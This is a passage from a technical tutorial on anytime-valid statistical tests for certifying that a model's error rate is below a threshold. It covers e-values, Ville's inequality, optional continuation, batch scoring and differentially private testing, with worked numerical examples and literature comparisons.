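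The proof can be sketched with a graph of any e-value against the loss, which runs from 0 to 1. For any loss below θ and any loss above it, some mixture of the two has a mean of exactly θ, so the null hypothesis allows it. The expected e-value under this mixture is the height, at θ, of the line joining the two points on the graph, and under the null it can't exceed 1. Because this holds for every such pair, some straight line has height 1 at θ and lies on or above the whole graph. That line is a betting factor, and a tester who uses it never does worse than with the original e-value.

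Clerico notes that the best class for the breach test's one-sided null hypothesis consists of the same lines with λ from 0 to 1/θ. Replacing each loss with 1 minus the loss gives the corresponding result for the certification test.

Clerico extends the result to sequences of losses with finitely many possible values, under the null hypothesis that the expected loss is θ at every step, whatever came before. If we also assume that the losses are independent draws from one fixed distribution, there are valid e-values that no betting strategy can match. Clerico's example has a threshold of ½ and losses of 0, ½ or 1. The e-value equals 4 if the first loss is 1 and the second is ½, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is at most ½ when the two losses are independent draws from the same distribution. If we assume only that the expected loss is ½ at each step, whatever came before, its expected value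 can reach 2. This happens when the first loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the second is always ½. Nobody has yet described all the e-values that are valid under the stronger assumption. With 0-1 losses and an error rate of exactly θ at every step, the stronger assumption adds nothing, because the losses are already independent draws with the same probability of error.

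## Why the test may be read after every batch

The exact binomial test keeps the chance of a false certificate below 5% only if the tester fixes the sample size in advance and looks at the result once. In practice, labels arrive in batches, and the tester looks at each batch before deciding whether to pay for another. If the tester repeats the test at every look, a model whose error exceeds the threshold gets several chances to pass.

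Suppose a model's true error rate is exactly 5%. The exact test's cutoff at 100 samples is 1 error, and the model passes 3.7% of the time. The cutoff is 4 errors at 200 samples and 8 at 300, and each test is valid on its own. But a tester who checks at each of these sample sizes until the model passes will certify it 5.3% of the time by the second check and 7.1% by the third.

### How fast the error grows

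In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results while still running. Of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Pocock also tabulated the chance of at least one false rejection when researchers repeat a 5% test at equal intervals on accumulating, normally distributed data. The last column below shows a formula that people often use to estimate this chance.

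| Number of looks, t | Chance of a false rejection (Pocock) | 1 − 0.95ᵗ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | almost 100% |

The formula 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ assumes that the tests are independent, as they would be if each used new data. When data accumulate, the tests overlap. The first 100 samples make up half of the first 200, so the second result tends to resemble the first, and the formula overstates how much repeated testing raises the false-positive rate. In the binomial example above, treating the three tests as independent would give 9.4% instead of 7.1%. The true rate still approaches 100% as testing continues, so a tester who never stops will eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

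Simulations give similar figures. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, found that with 100 looks the ordinary test falsely rejected in 37.6% of simulated studies and an e-value test in 2.2%. Ly, Boehm and colleagues, in *A Tutorial on Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, report rates of 43.2% and 3.6% for 200 looks. In *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), which used 0-1 data with looks after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 observations, the rates were 16.5% and 3.1%. The 16.5% is above Pocock's 14% for five looks, probably because the sample roughly doubled each time, so successive looks had less data in common.

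People who check their results while still collecting data may not think they are doing anything wrong. In a well-known psychology experiment on "power posing", the team tested about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checked the effect along the way. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) quotes the lead author as saying that this "seemed like saving money" at the time.

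A p-value depends on what the researcher would have done had the data been different. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, give the example of a coin that lands heads, heads, tails and then heads five times. If the plan was to toss it eight times, the p-value for a fair coin is 3.5%. If the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, the p-value is 7.8%. Somebody who receives only the eight results cannot tell which p-value is right. However, the likelihood ratio comparing a coin with a 75% chance of heads to a fair coin is 8.5 under either plan.

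### Ville's inequality

The wealth from the previous section has a property that makes repeated looks harmless. Under the null hypothesis, its expected value after the next sample is never more than its current value:

E[Wₜ | L₁, …, Lₜ₋₁] ≤ Wₜ₋₁.

A sequence with this property is a supermartingale. If it also starts at 1 and never goes below zero, statisticians call it a *test supermartingale*. An example is the money of a gambler whose games are all either fair or in the house's favor.

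Ville's inequality limits the probability that a test supermartingale ever reaches 1/α. The proof takes four steps.

1. Choose any number of samples n. Let the tester bet as usual, but stop betting (set λ = 0) as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. Call the wealth under this policy V.
2. The decision to stop betting uses only past losses, so V is also a test supermartingale, and the expected value of Vₙ is at most 1.
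3. If the original wealth W reached 1/α at any point in the first n samples, V stayed at that level, so Vₙ ≥ 1/α. If W never did, Vₙ = Wₙ < 1/α. By Markov's inequality, P(Vₙ ≥ 1/α) ≤ α, so W reaches 1/α within n samples with probability at most α.
4. This bound is the same for every n, so it also holds with no limit on the number of samples.

Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20, whereas Markov's inequality applied directly to Wₙ gives a much weaker guarantee, which covers only one planned time. Suppose a tester uses the fixed bet λ = 0.632 on a model with an error rate of exactly 5%. After 200 samples, the wealth is at least 20 in only 0.9% of tests, but it has reached 20 at some point in 2.6% of them. The share of tests that have reached 20 at some point rises to 3.6% by 300 samples and levels off at about 4.9% however long the test runs.

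The false-rejection rate stays just below 5% because the wealth usually jumps slightly past 20 rather than reaching it exactly. If testing ends at a known sample size, the rate falls further below 5%, since many tests end with some wealth but no rejection. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) replaces the inequality with an equation that accounts for both the overshoot and the leftover wealth, so a tester who fixes the maximum sample size in advance can look for a rejection limit below 1/α.

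### E-processes and optional continuation

An e-process is a sequence of nonnegative values e₁, e₂, … such that, under the null hypothesis,

E[e_τ] ≤ 1 for every stopping time τ.

A stopping time is any rule for ending the test that uses only what has happened so far. The rule need not be written down or even sensible. Ly and colleagues give examples such as stopping because the money ran out, a reviewer demanded 37 more observations, or the lead researcher resigned. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, and a test supermartingale is enough for the certification test. For some other null hypotheses, no useful test supermartingale exists. The tester can then bet separately against each distribution the null hypothesis allows and report the lowest wealth, which is an e-process.

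With λ = 0.632, the earlier 3 errors in 100 samples leave a wealth of 1.3. The tester buys another 100 labels, which contain 1 error, and the wealth rises to 11.3. A hospital that wants to use the model asks for stronger evidence. The tester chooses a batch of only 19 because the wealth is close to its target. All 19 answers are correct, the wealth reaches 20.5, and the model passes. Although the tester looked three times, extended the test twice and changed the batch size after seeing the results, the risk of a false certificate is still at most 5%. If the budget had run out at 200 samples, the tester could have reported 11.3 as a valid e-value.

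Continuing a finished test in this way is called optional continuation. It works because the new data only have to supply a factor whose expected value, given everything already known, is at most 1. Another laboratory could supply that factor using a different bet, if it draws fresh samples from the same population and tests the same null hypothesis. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies e-processes to audits in which the auditor also chooses what to sample next based on earlier results.

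After the wealth has reached 20, the tester may stop or continue. If the next answer is wrong, the wealth falls from 20.5 to 8.2. The certificate remains valid because Ville's inequality covers the highest value the wealth ever reaches. But that highest value is not itself an e-value, so the tester should report the current e-value, 8.2, to anyone who wants to multiply it by later evidence.

Early stopping distorts the observed error rate. A model with a true error rate of 2% that passes after 97 samples, the earliest possible point, has an observed rate of 0%. Its certificate supports only the claim that the true rate is below 5%.

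### What voids the guarantee

The proof requires the tester to fix each bet before seeing the loss, keep the same null hypothesis, and count every sample. It also requires each new loss, given the past, to have the model's true error rate as its expected value. If any of these conditions fails, the test can issue meaningless certificates, for example to a model with an error rate of exactly 5%.

If a tester chooses λ after seeing the batch, the bet is not predictable, and the trick from the previous section works on whole batches too. Suppose the tester collects 100 labels and applies the constant bet that gives the largest factor on them. That factor has an expected value of 2.6 for this model, and it is never below 1 because the tester can always choose λ = 0.

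Suppose a model's true error rate is 6% and its wealth against the 5% threshold is not growing, so the tester raises the threshold θ to 7% and recalculates. Each factor now has an expected value of 1 + 0.632 × 0.01, and after 300 samples the expected wealth is 6.6. This is evidence that the rate is below 7% if the tester had fixed the betting rule for that threshold in advance. It is not evidence that the rate is below 5%, because the null hypothesis has changed. A tester who kept raising θ could eventually pass any model with an error rate below 100%.

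Dropping bad batches invalidates the test. Suppose a tester works in batches of 20 and discards any batch with two or more errors as "probably mislabelled". For a model with a 5% error rate, the retained batches have an average error rate of 2.6%, so with λ = 0.632 the model is certain to pass eventually, typically after about 440 retained samples. The tester has used the losses to choose which samples count, so the expected loss of a counted sample is no longer the model's error rate. Ly and colleagues call this a retroactive stop. A researcher who collects 90 observations and reports the best 40 has likewise used later data to choose an earlier stopping point.

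Correcting wrong labels is reasonable, but re-examining only the apparent errors changes the loss after the tester has seen it. If the tester excuses half of those errors, a 5% error rate becomes 2.5%. Reviewing every label without knowing the model's answer avoids this problem.

Reusing samples increases the wealth without adding evidence. One error in 100 samples gives a wealth of 8.7, and running the same 100 samples through the formula again raises it to 75, well over the limit. On the second pass the losses are already known, so each loss's expected value given the past is its observed value.

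Suppose a tester makes the boldest bet on 59 samples. After an error, the tester discards the run and starts again with new samples and a wealth of 1, until a run succeeds. Each run has a 4.8% chance of passing a model with a 5% error rate, so the chance of at least one pass within ten runs is 39%. The formula for independent looks is correct here because the runs share no samples. Each run yields a valid e-value, but the sequence of results is not an e-process because it leaves out the wealth lost in earlier runs. Presenting the best of several candidate models raises a similar problem.

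Ramdas and Wang remark that no method based purely on the reported data can remain valid when results are selectively reported. The practical defence is to log the threshold, the betting rule and each sample before its label is known.

### Where the ideas came from

Jean Ville proved the inequality in a 1939 thesis on the foundations of probability. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for industrial quality control. The test updates a likelihood ratio with each item and stops when the ratio is high enough to reject the null hypothesis or low enough to accept it. In a 1947 review of Wald's book, George Barnard asked for a looser method, in which scientists deliberate after each batch about whether to continue and perhaps change the experiment.

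William Feller had noticed the danger of peeking in research on extrasensory perception by 1940, and in 1954 Francis Anscombe named it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Herbert Robbins and colleagues, including Donald Darling, David Siegmund and Tze Leung Lai, later built tests that could run indefinitely and confidence intervals that stay valid at all times. Ramdas and colleagues say that this work remained a small niche until about 2017. Several groups arrived at similar methods under different names between 2018 and 2020, and five of the researchers settled on the term "e-value" in a video call in 2020.

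### Fixed samples and planned looks

Being free to stop at any time has a drawback. The table compares three designs for a tester who can collect at most 300 labels. The first column of figures is for a good model, with an error rate of 2%, and the last is for a model at the 5% threshold.

| Design | Certifies a 2% model | Average labels used on it | Certifies a 5% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test, one look at 300 samples | 85% | 300 | 3.4% |
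| Three planned looks, at 100, 200 and 300 | 86% | 223 | 5.0% |
| E-value test with λ = 0.632, checked after every label | 74% | 203 | 3.6% |

The exact test at one look is the best choice when the labels already exist or arrive all at once, and no more can be added. It is simple and uses a fixed-size sample efficiently. But if a tester finds 9 errors in the 300 samples, one too many to pass, the test provides no valid way to label another 100 and test again.

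Designs with planned looks are called group-sequential. The one in the table passes the model if it makes no errors in the first 100 samples, at most 4 in the first 200 or at most 8 in all 300. Its total risk of a false certificate is just under 5%. Pocock used the same stricter significance level at every look, 1.58% with five looks and 1.06% with ten. Klim McPherson had already published almost the same figure for ten looks in a 1974 article, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

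Pocock calculated that a trial with five looks may need up to 21% more patients than a trial with one, but needs 31% fewer on average if the treatment difference is as large as the designers assumed. Twenty looks instead of five lower the average by only another 3%. Stricter levels also mean that some results are no longer significant. In Pocock's example of a lymphoma trial, the fifth look gave a p-value below 5% but not below 1.58%, so the apparent advantage of one drug combination remained "interesting but inconclusive".

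For a certification with a firm maximum sample and a few scheduled looks at the data, a group-sequential design is probably better than an e-value test because it certifies more good models for the same budget. Later versions allow the timing of the looks to vary, but they still need a maximum sample size, and Ly and colleagues note that they control the error only up to that size. The three-look design above has used its full 5% error allowance by 300 samples. The e-value test can continue past that and will eventually certify every model with a 2% error rate, after about 247 labels on average. It is the better choice when nobody can say in advance how many labels there will be, when different parties may add data later, or when the tester can't be held to a schedule.

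### Bayesian stopping and optstop

A Bayesian tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible error rates, and updates it with the data. The updated distribution, the posterior, depends on the data and the prior but not on why the tester stopped collecting data. Many Bayesians conclude that they can stop whenever they like.

The conclusion is correct for posterior probabilities. Suppose the tester initially considers all error rates from 0 to 100% equally likely and certifies a model once the posterior probability of a rate below 5% exceeds 95%. If models' error rates did follow that prior, at least 95% of the certified models would be safe. But a model with an error rate of exactly 5% has about a 12% chance of passing within 180 samples if the tester checks after each one, and it is certain to pass eventually if testing continues. The Bayesian guarantee holds on average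 over the prior, so it does not limit the chance of certifying each unsafe model as α does. Ramdas and colleagues accept that planned peeking does not affect inference from a prior that expresses real beliefs, and they attribute the problem to default priors chosen for convenience.

A developer with a long record of similar models may have a prior worth using, and Bayesian stopping can then directly answer questions such as how likely this model is to be safe. If a regulator has to convince a sceptical developer, or the reverse, the two will find it hard to agree on a prior. The Bayesian and anytime-valid approaches overlap, because for 0-1 losses and a rate of exactly 5%, the uniform mixture of bets from the previous section is a Bayes factor, the Bayesian measure of evidence, and Ville's inequality applies to it.

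Other Bayesian rules stop sampling when an estimate is precise enough, rather than when it supports a verdict. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes one such rule, which the UK AI Security Institute released in August 2026 as a software package called optstop. During an evaluation of a language model, optstop computes a credible interval, the range that contains the true score with 97% posterior probability. It stops sampling a task when the interval is narrower than a chosen width or has almost stopped shrinking. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that rare successes have a chance to appear before sampling stops.

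Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, most with 200 test items and 10 attempts at each. Every run was completed in full while optstop recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping at those points would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials, and the scores there differed from the full scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. These savings are relative to a generous plan, and Pilditch expects smaller savings for evaluations with fewer items or attempts.

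A narrow interval does not limit how often unsafe classifiers are certified. Pilditch calls the width a precision target rather than an accuracy guarantee, and in one set of simulations, intervals with a nominal 94% level contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Precision is also the wrong goal when deciding whether the error is below a threshold. For a model with a 40% error rate, a simple 97% interval takes about 1,800 independent samples to shrink to a width of 5 percentage points, whereas the breach test with λ = 0.632 raises the alarm after about 20. For a model with a 4% error rate, the interval reaches that width after about 300 samples, but it runs from roughly 1.5% to 6.5%, which is too wide to determine whether the error is below the threshold.

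Optstop is more suitable for measuring how well a model does on hundreds of tasks, with no single limit to meet. A tester can also combine it with a certification test. When optstop halts depends only on past data, so the halting point is a legitimate stopping time and the wealth at that point is a valid e-value. But the tester must draw the items at random from the population of interest and count only the first attempt at each, because a second attempt at the same item is not a fresh sample.

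## What the batch size changes

A tester may score labels one at a time, in batches of 128 or in batches of 1,000. The risk of a false certificate is at most 5% in each case, as long as each batch yields a valid e-value. But the batch size affects how long the tester waits for a verdict and how much evidence each label contributes. If the tester adds random noise to protect privacy, the batch size can also determine whether the test ever reaches a verdict.

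The bound still holds because the tester chooses the size of the next batch, and how to score it, before drawing it. A tester may extend a finished test for the same reason. The batches can vary in size and come at irregular intervals. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) points out that a trial can update its evidence whenever new outcomes arrive, even if one treatment group fills faster than the other, as long as the next bet depends only on past data.

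### Three ways to score a batch

Suppose the error threshold is 5% and a model answers all 128 inputs in a batch correctly. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how the tester combines the 128 losses into one e-value.

One way to update the wealth after a batch of 128 samples is to multiply it by a separate factor for each sample, as in the earlier sections. With the largest permitted bet, each correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95, so a batch with no errors multiplies it by 0.95⁻¹²⁸, or about 710.

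The tester can also compute the average loss of the batch, L̄, and bet on it once, with the factor 1 + λ(θ − L̄). This is also a valid e-value, but λ still cannot exceed 1.053, because the average loss could be 1. The factor is therefore at most 1.05, even if the batch contains no errors. To reach a wealth of 20, the tester would need 59 batches without errors, or 7,552 correct answers, compared with 59 correct answers when betting on each one separately.

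The tester can also start a fresh mixture of bets in every batch and multiply the results. With bets spread uniformly from 0 to 1.053, 128 correct answers give an e-value of 110. The largest bet alone gives 710, because most bets in the mixture are smaller, but a single error would reduce its e-value to zero while leaving the mixture's above zero.

The next table shows how much one batch of 128 increases the natural logarithm of the wealth on average. Certification requires a total increase of about 3.0.

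| True error rate | Best constant bet on each sample | Mixture restarted in each batch | Largest bet on the batch average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.17 | 2.71 | 0.041 |
| 2% | 1.55 | 1.38 | 0.031 |
| 3% | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.021 |
| 4% | 0.14 | −0.22 | 0.010 |

Certifying a model with a 2% error rate takes about 12,400 labels when betting on batch averages, compared with 247 when betting on single samples. The difference is smaller in a breach test, where λ can go up to 20. If the true error rate is 10%, a bet on the average of 128 losses increases log-wealth by about 0.65 per batch. The best bets on single samples increase it by 2.64 over the same 128 losses, so the batch bet achieves about a quarter of the growth.

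The one advantage of betting on the average is that it stays valid when the losses within a batch depend on one another, because it requires only the *expected average* to be right. Suppose each batch consists of 128 photographs from one clinic, and the model gets all of them right in 95% of clinics and all of them wrong in the rest. Its error rate is 5%, so it should not pass. But multiplying a factor for each photograph would give an e-value of 710 in 95% of batches, and the expected value would be about 675 instead of 1. Such a batch is effectively one observation, and the bet on the average treats it as one. Testers who can draw inputs independently should do so and bet on each sample.

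### Betting on the number of errors

An e-value can also depend only on whether the batch's error count is at or below a cutoff. A model with an error rate of exactly 5% makes 2 or fewer errors in 128 samples 4.3% of the time, so an e-value that equals 1/0.043, or about 23.5, when there are at most 2 errors and 0 otherwise is valid. This is the exact binomial test rewritten as a bet, and as with the boldest bet, losing it leaves nothing to bet on later batches.

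That makes it unsuitable for most batches but very good for the last one. Suppose a tester has a wealth of 4.69 and money for 128 more labels. Certification requires multiplying that wealth by 4.26. A model with a 5% error rate makes 4 or fewer errors 22.8% of the time, so a ticket that pays out on that event can multiply the wealth by 4.39, which is enough. A model with a 2% error rate wins this bet 89% of the time. If the tester kept betting λ = 0.632 on each sample and looked at the end of the batch, the same model would pass only with 2 or fewer errors, which happens 53% of the time. The tester has to choose the ticket before seeing any of the batch's losses.

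In principle, a tester loses nothing by betting sample by sample instead of in batches. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) proves, for permutation tests, that a sequence of bets can reproduce every e-value based on the count after a fixed number of steps. The same holds for error counts when the losses are 0 or 1 and the samples are independent. Before each sample, the tester chooses λ so that the wealth after that sample will equal the expected value of the final e-value, given the results up to that point and an error rate of exactly 5%.

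### The cost of relearning the bet

Restarting the mixture in every batch discards the information from earlier batches about which bet is best. With 3 errors in a first batch of 128 and 2 in a second, the restarted mixture ends with a wealth of 9.2. A mixture that carries its weights over ends with 10.9, and a tester who knew to bet 0.632 from the start ends with 25.

The difference between restarting and carrying over is small in this example because there is only one restart, but it grows with each additional one. In a single run, the shortfall behind the best constant bet grows only logarithmically with the length of the run. A tester who restarts incurs that shortfall again in every batch, so the total grows in proportion to the number of batches.

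For models with error rates near the threshold, restarting the mixture can lose more wealth than the evidence adds. A mixture restarted every 128 samples no longer eventually certifies every model with an error rate below 5%, as the last row of the table shows. The wealth of a model with a 4% error rate shrinks by about a fifth in a typical batch, so more labels make certification less likely. The wealth would grow on average only if each batch held well over 500 samples. A mixture restarted after every sample can't adjust its bet to the data. It always bets its starting average of 0.526, which suits a 2% model but drives the wealth of a 4% model toward zero.

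Any method that estimates its bets from data can bet poorly at the start. In *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026) note that early estimates of the growth rate are noisy because they rest on few data, and can lead to bets that are too aggressive. They shrink the bet while the estimate is uncertain. A test that restarts in every batch spends much of its time in this early phase.

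The simplest solution is to run one mixture over all the samples, without restarting it, and record its wealth at the end of each batch. Dividing each recorded wealth by the previous one gives a valid e-value for the batch between them. Alternatively, the tester can use the results of earlier batches to choose one λ for each new batch and keep it fixed throughout that batch. This loses little after the first few batches.

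### Waiting for the end of the batch

Suppose the wealth reaches 20 after 247 samples, the average for a model with a 2% error rate. A tester who checks the wealth after every batch of 20 samples issues the certificate at 260 samples. With batches of 128, the certificate comes at 256 samples, with batches of 200 at 400, and with batches of 1,000 at 1,000.

The figure for batches of 128 is unusually favorable because 247 falls just before the end of a batch, and individual tests vary widely. With λ = 0.632 and checks only at the end of each batch of 128, a model with a 2% error rate passes in the first batch 27% of the time, within two batches 62% of the time and within three about 80% of the time. On average the test uses about 330 labels instead of 247. Part of the increase comes from waiting for the batch to end, and the rest comes from tests in which the wealth reaches 20 during a batch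 but falls below it again before the tester checks.

The tester can recover those cases by recording the order of the samples. A wealth of 20 partway through a batch is enough, even if the tester calculates it afterwards. But the order must be fixed before anyone knows the losses. For example, with λ = 0.632, a batch of 128 with 3 errors ends with a wealth of 3.1 in any order. If someone sorts the errors to the end, the wealth reaches 49 after the 125 correct answers, and the model appears to pass.

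Stopping partway through a batch is also risky when the tester updates the wealth only at the end. Suppose the model is exactly at the threshold and a tester with a wealth of 1 makes the boldest bet on a batch of 59. The batch has no errors 4.8% of the time, which raises the wealth to 20.6. If the tester abandons the batch at the first error and reports the old wealth of 1, the expected reported wealth is almost 2. The guarantee for the batch holds only if the tester finishes it, so the tester must either score every started batch in full or bet on each sample and include the partial batch.

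Looking at the data less often can sometimes increase a test's power. In *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values*, Koning (2023) describes how a tester can build a stronger test by deliberately using less of the available information, because the evidence then has to be valid for fewer stopping rules. This gains little for independent 0-1 losses, since bets on single samples can already match any bet on the batch's error count.

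### An experiment with batches of 128

Csillag and Mesquita give a worked example of batch testing with a restarted mixture. They took the first 100,000 records of a public forest cover dataset, trained a random forest on 45% of them to predict the type of vegetation on a plot of land, and measured its 0-1 loss on another 15%. The remaining 40,000 records were the stream of new data, enough for 312 full batches of 128. They simulated a change partway through the stream that made the model's predictions worse.

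The threshold θ was the loss on the 15,000 validation records plus 0.05. The test looks for a breach of this threshold, so a wealth of 20 raises an alarm and cannot certify the model. Each batch used a new mixture with λ uniform between 0 and 0.2/θ, and the wealth was the product of the batches' e-values. Because λ is capped at 0.2/θ, a correct answer can reduce the wealth by at most a fifth.

The experiment ran the test with and without privacy noise and plotted the logarithm of the wealth. The test without noise rejected soon after the change, and the private versions often did so at nearly the same point. This shows that the method can detect a marked deterioration. The plots give little evidence of how often it would miss a smaller one or raise a false alarm, which would take many repeated streams to measure. The delay in detection also depends on how much wealth the test lost before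 the change.

Anyone who wants to reproduce the method should correct the printed formula for the bet. The paper defines the bet on sample i as

λᵢ = E[λ × ∏ⱼ₌₁ⁱ (1 + λ(Yⱼ − θ))] / E[∏ⱼ₌₁ⁱ (1 + λ(Yⱼ − θ))],

where Yⱼ is the loss on sample j and the expected values are averages over the mixture's bets. Both products include sample i itself, so the bet would depend on the loss it is betting on. They should stop at sample i − 1.

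With θ = 5%, the mixture runs from 0 to 4, and the correct bet on the first sample is 2. The printed formula instead gives 2.44 if the model's answer is wrong and 1.93 if it is right. If the model's error rate is exactly 5%, the resulting factor has an expected value of 1.024 instead of 1, and the excess compounds with each sample. The printed formula appears to be a misprint, because a proof in the paper's appendix writes the e-value as the plain average of the constant bets' wealths. That average is valid, and it equals the product only when the formula stops at i − 1.

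### Noise for privacy

Evidence can leak information about individuals. In an earlier example, one more wrong answer lowered the wealth from 20.5 to 8.2. If a hospital published the wealth after every patient, anyone who knew who the latest patient was would learn from such a drop that the program had misdiagnosed that person.

Differential privacy is a standard way to limit such leaks. It requires that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probabilities of what is published. Csillag and Mesquita use a version called Rényi differential privacy, which has two settings. The budget limits how far the probabilities may differ, so a smaller budget means stronger protection. The order sets how much weight goes to rare, especially revealing outputs, and a higher order is stricter.

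Their method multiplies each batch's e-value by e^(−ξ), where ξ is a normally distributed random number with mean m and variance 2m. The mean is

m = order × Δ² / (4 × budget),

where Δ is the largest change that one record can make to the logarithm of the batch's e-value. With this mean and variance, e^(−ξ) has an expected value of exactly 1, so the noisy e-value is still valid. On the logarithmic scale, though, the noise subtracts m on average. Csillag and Mesquita prove that some loss is unavoidable. The exponential function is convex, so random noise with a mean of zero would push the expected value above 1.

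The tester adds privacy noise once per batch rather than once per sample. Each record belongs to a single batch, so the privacy budget does not run out as batches accumulate. Privacy is also a reason to restart the mixture with each batch. If the weights learned from one batch influenced the next, each record would affect several published numbers, and hiding it would take more noise.

Suppose the threshold is 5%, the true error rate is 10%, the order is 2 and the budget is 0.5. The largest permitted bet is 4, so an error multiplies the wealth by 1 + 4 × 0.95 = 4.8. Δ is the logarithm of 4.8, about 1.57, and the noise lowers the log-wealth by 1.57² = 2.46 in a typical batch. This multiplies the wealth by about a twelfth, but occasional large increases keep the noise's average multiplier at 1.

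The best bet increases the logarithm of the wealth by 0.0207 per sample. The table compares these gains with the loss caused by the noise.

| Batch size | Gain with best bet | Gain with restarted mixture | Best bet after noise | Mixture after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.3 | 0.9 | −1.1 | −1.5 |
| 128 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 256 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

With batches of 64, the test tends not to raise the alarm, even though the model makes twice as many errors as the threshold allows. More data do not help, because each new batch reduces the evidence on average. With batches of 128, a tester who knew the best bet would gain just enough evidence to raise the alarm after about 16 batches, but the restarted mixture, which has to learn the bet, loses evidence on average. With batches of 256, two batches are usually enough. Without noise, the best bet needs about 145 samples.

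The false-alarm bound is 5% in every row of the table, so checking only that the method is valid would not reveal that one batch size works and another almost never does.

Limiting the size of the bets would also help, because the noise depends on the largest bet the mixture allows, even if that bet turns out to be useless. In this example the best bet is 1.05, but the mixture runs up to 4. If the tester fixed λ at 1.05, an error would only double the wealth, and the noise would subtract 0.48 per batch instead of 2.46. A batch of 64 would then gain 0.8 on average, but the test would be somewhat slower on models with much higher error rates.

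The same calculation is encouraging for private certification. With λ fixed at 0.526, an error halves the wealth, so the noise again lowers the average logarithm of wealth by 0.48 per batch. A model with a 2% error rate raises it by 1.48 per batch of 128, for a net gain of 1.0. The average logarithm would therefore reach 3.0 after three batches, or 384 labels.

A higher threshold also reduces the penalty from noise, because it lowers the cap of 0.2/θ on bets. At θ = 15%, the penalty would be 0.57 per batch at the same privacy setting. The forest-cover experiment set the threshold at the validation loss plus 5 points, so it was above 5% and the penalty was smaller than in the table.

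Csillag and Mesquita tried orders of 2, 10 and 50 and budgets from 0.01 to 1, and describe the private test as remarkably accurate even for small budgets, but that cannot be true of every combination. At order 50 and a budget of 0.01, the noise removes more than twice as much evidence as a batch of 128 could add, even if the model got every answer wrong, whatever the threshold. Another of their experiments shows how abruptly noise can erase evidence. Using a related form of privacy, they tested the hypothesis that a rate was 40% when it was really 50%. Without noise, the p-value from the e-value was about 2 in a million. With normally distributed noise and a budget of 0.1, it was 1, which is no evidence against the hypothesis. At a budget of 0.5, on a new sample, the noise made almost no difference.

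Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, worked well where it could be used. But it gives a valid e-value only when Δ is small relative to the privacy budget, which excluded most of the stricter settings in the monitoring experiment.

### Batches that grow

Because the noise removes as much evidence from a small batch as from a large one, a single enormous batch would lose the least evidence but take the longest to produce a result. Jacobsen, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that researchers should not judge private tests by their long-run growth rate, because it ignores delay and rewards impractically large batches. They instead judge a test by its expected log wealth when the tester stops.

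The method publishes a new value at scheduled times and repeats the old value in between, which reveals nothing new. If the tester chooses a ratio of 3, for example, then from the first publication on, the expected log wealth is at least a third of what it would be in the same test without noise, whenever the tester stops. A ratio closer to the minimum gives more evidence in the end but delays the first publication.

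In the breach example, the error rate is 10% and the threshold is 5%. An error multiplies the wealth by 2 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.947, so swapping one record changes the log wealth by at most 0.75. At a privacy budget of 0.75 and a ratio of 3, the method would publish after about 171, 261, 354, 451 and 558 samples, with the later batches gradually getting longer. On average, the log wealth passes 3.0 at the third publication, after 354 samples. The tester has to supply the expected growth per sample to set this schedule, and overestimating it means publishing too soon and wasting evidence on noise.

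Jacobsen and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast evidence can accumulate in any private test of this kind, and their method comes within a chosen constant factor of it. It does this by clipping the likelihood ratio so that no single record can move the evidence too far. These results apply to tests between two fully specified distributions, such as error rates of exactly 5% and exactly 10%. Jacobsen and colleagues leave the wider question of testing "at most 5%" against "more than 5%" to future work.

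A private test can also publish only its decision. *DP-SPRT* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) adapts Wald's sequential test this way, using a mechanism that privately detects when the evidence leaves a fixed interval and then stops. Jacobsen and colleagues compared the two approaches on 0-1 data with a null rate of 30%, allowing a 2.5% chance of each kind of error. Their e-value method consistently stopped earlier over 100 trials per setting, though they warn against drawing strong conclusions from one experiment. The e-value method also has the advantage of producing a number that another tester can multiply by later evidence.

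Growing batches can also be useful when privacy isn't a concern. In *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026) test whether adding simulated data to a training set improves a model, using as few real test samples as possible. They compare the two models' losses on each real sample and average the differences over a batch. Then they repeatedly flip the signs of the differences at random and bet that the flipped average will be smaller than the real one. If the simulated data had no effect and the differences were symmetric around zero, the flipped average would have the same distribution as the real one, so the bets would be fair.

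Evidence builds up within and between batches. Each round of sign flips changes the wealth. If the wealth earned in a batch falls to half its starting value, the tester closes the batch and carries what is left to a new one that is 20% larger. The tester also moves on if further wins would add almost nothing, but then keeps the batch size the same. Tao and colleagues prove that the error bound holds if the batches are independent, the tester fixes each size before drawing the batch, and the decision to close a batch uses only the flips already seen. The tester must carry over the wealth from a failed batch, because resetting it to 1 each time would be the invalid restart described in the previous section.

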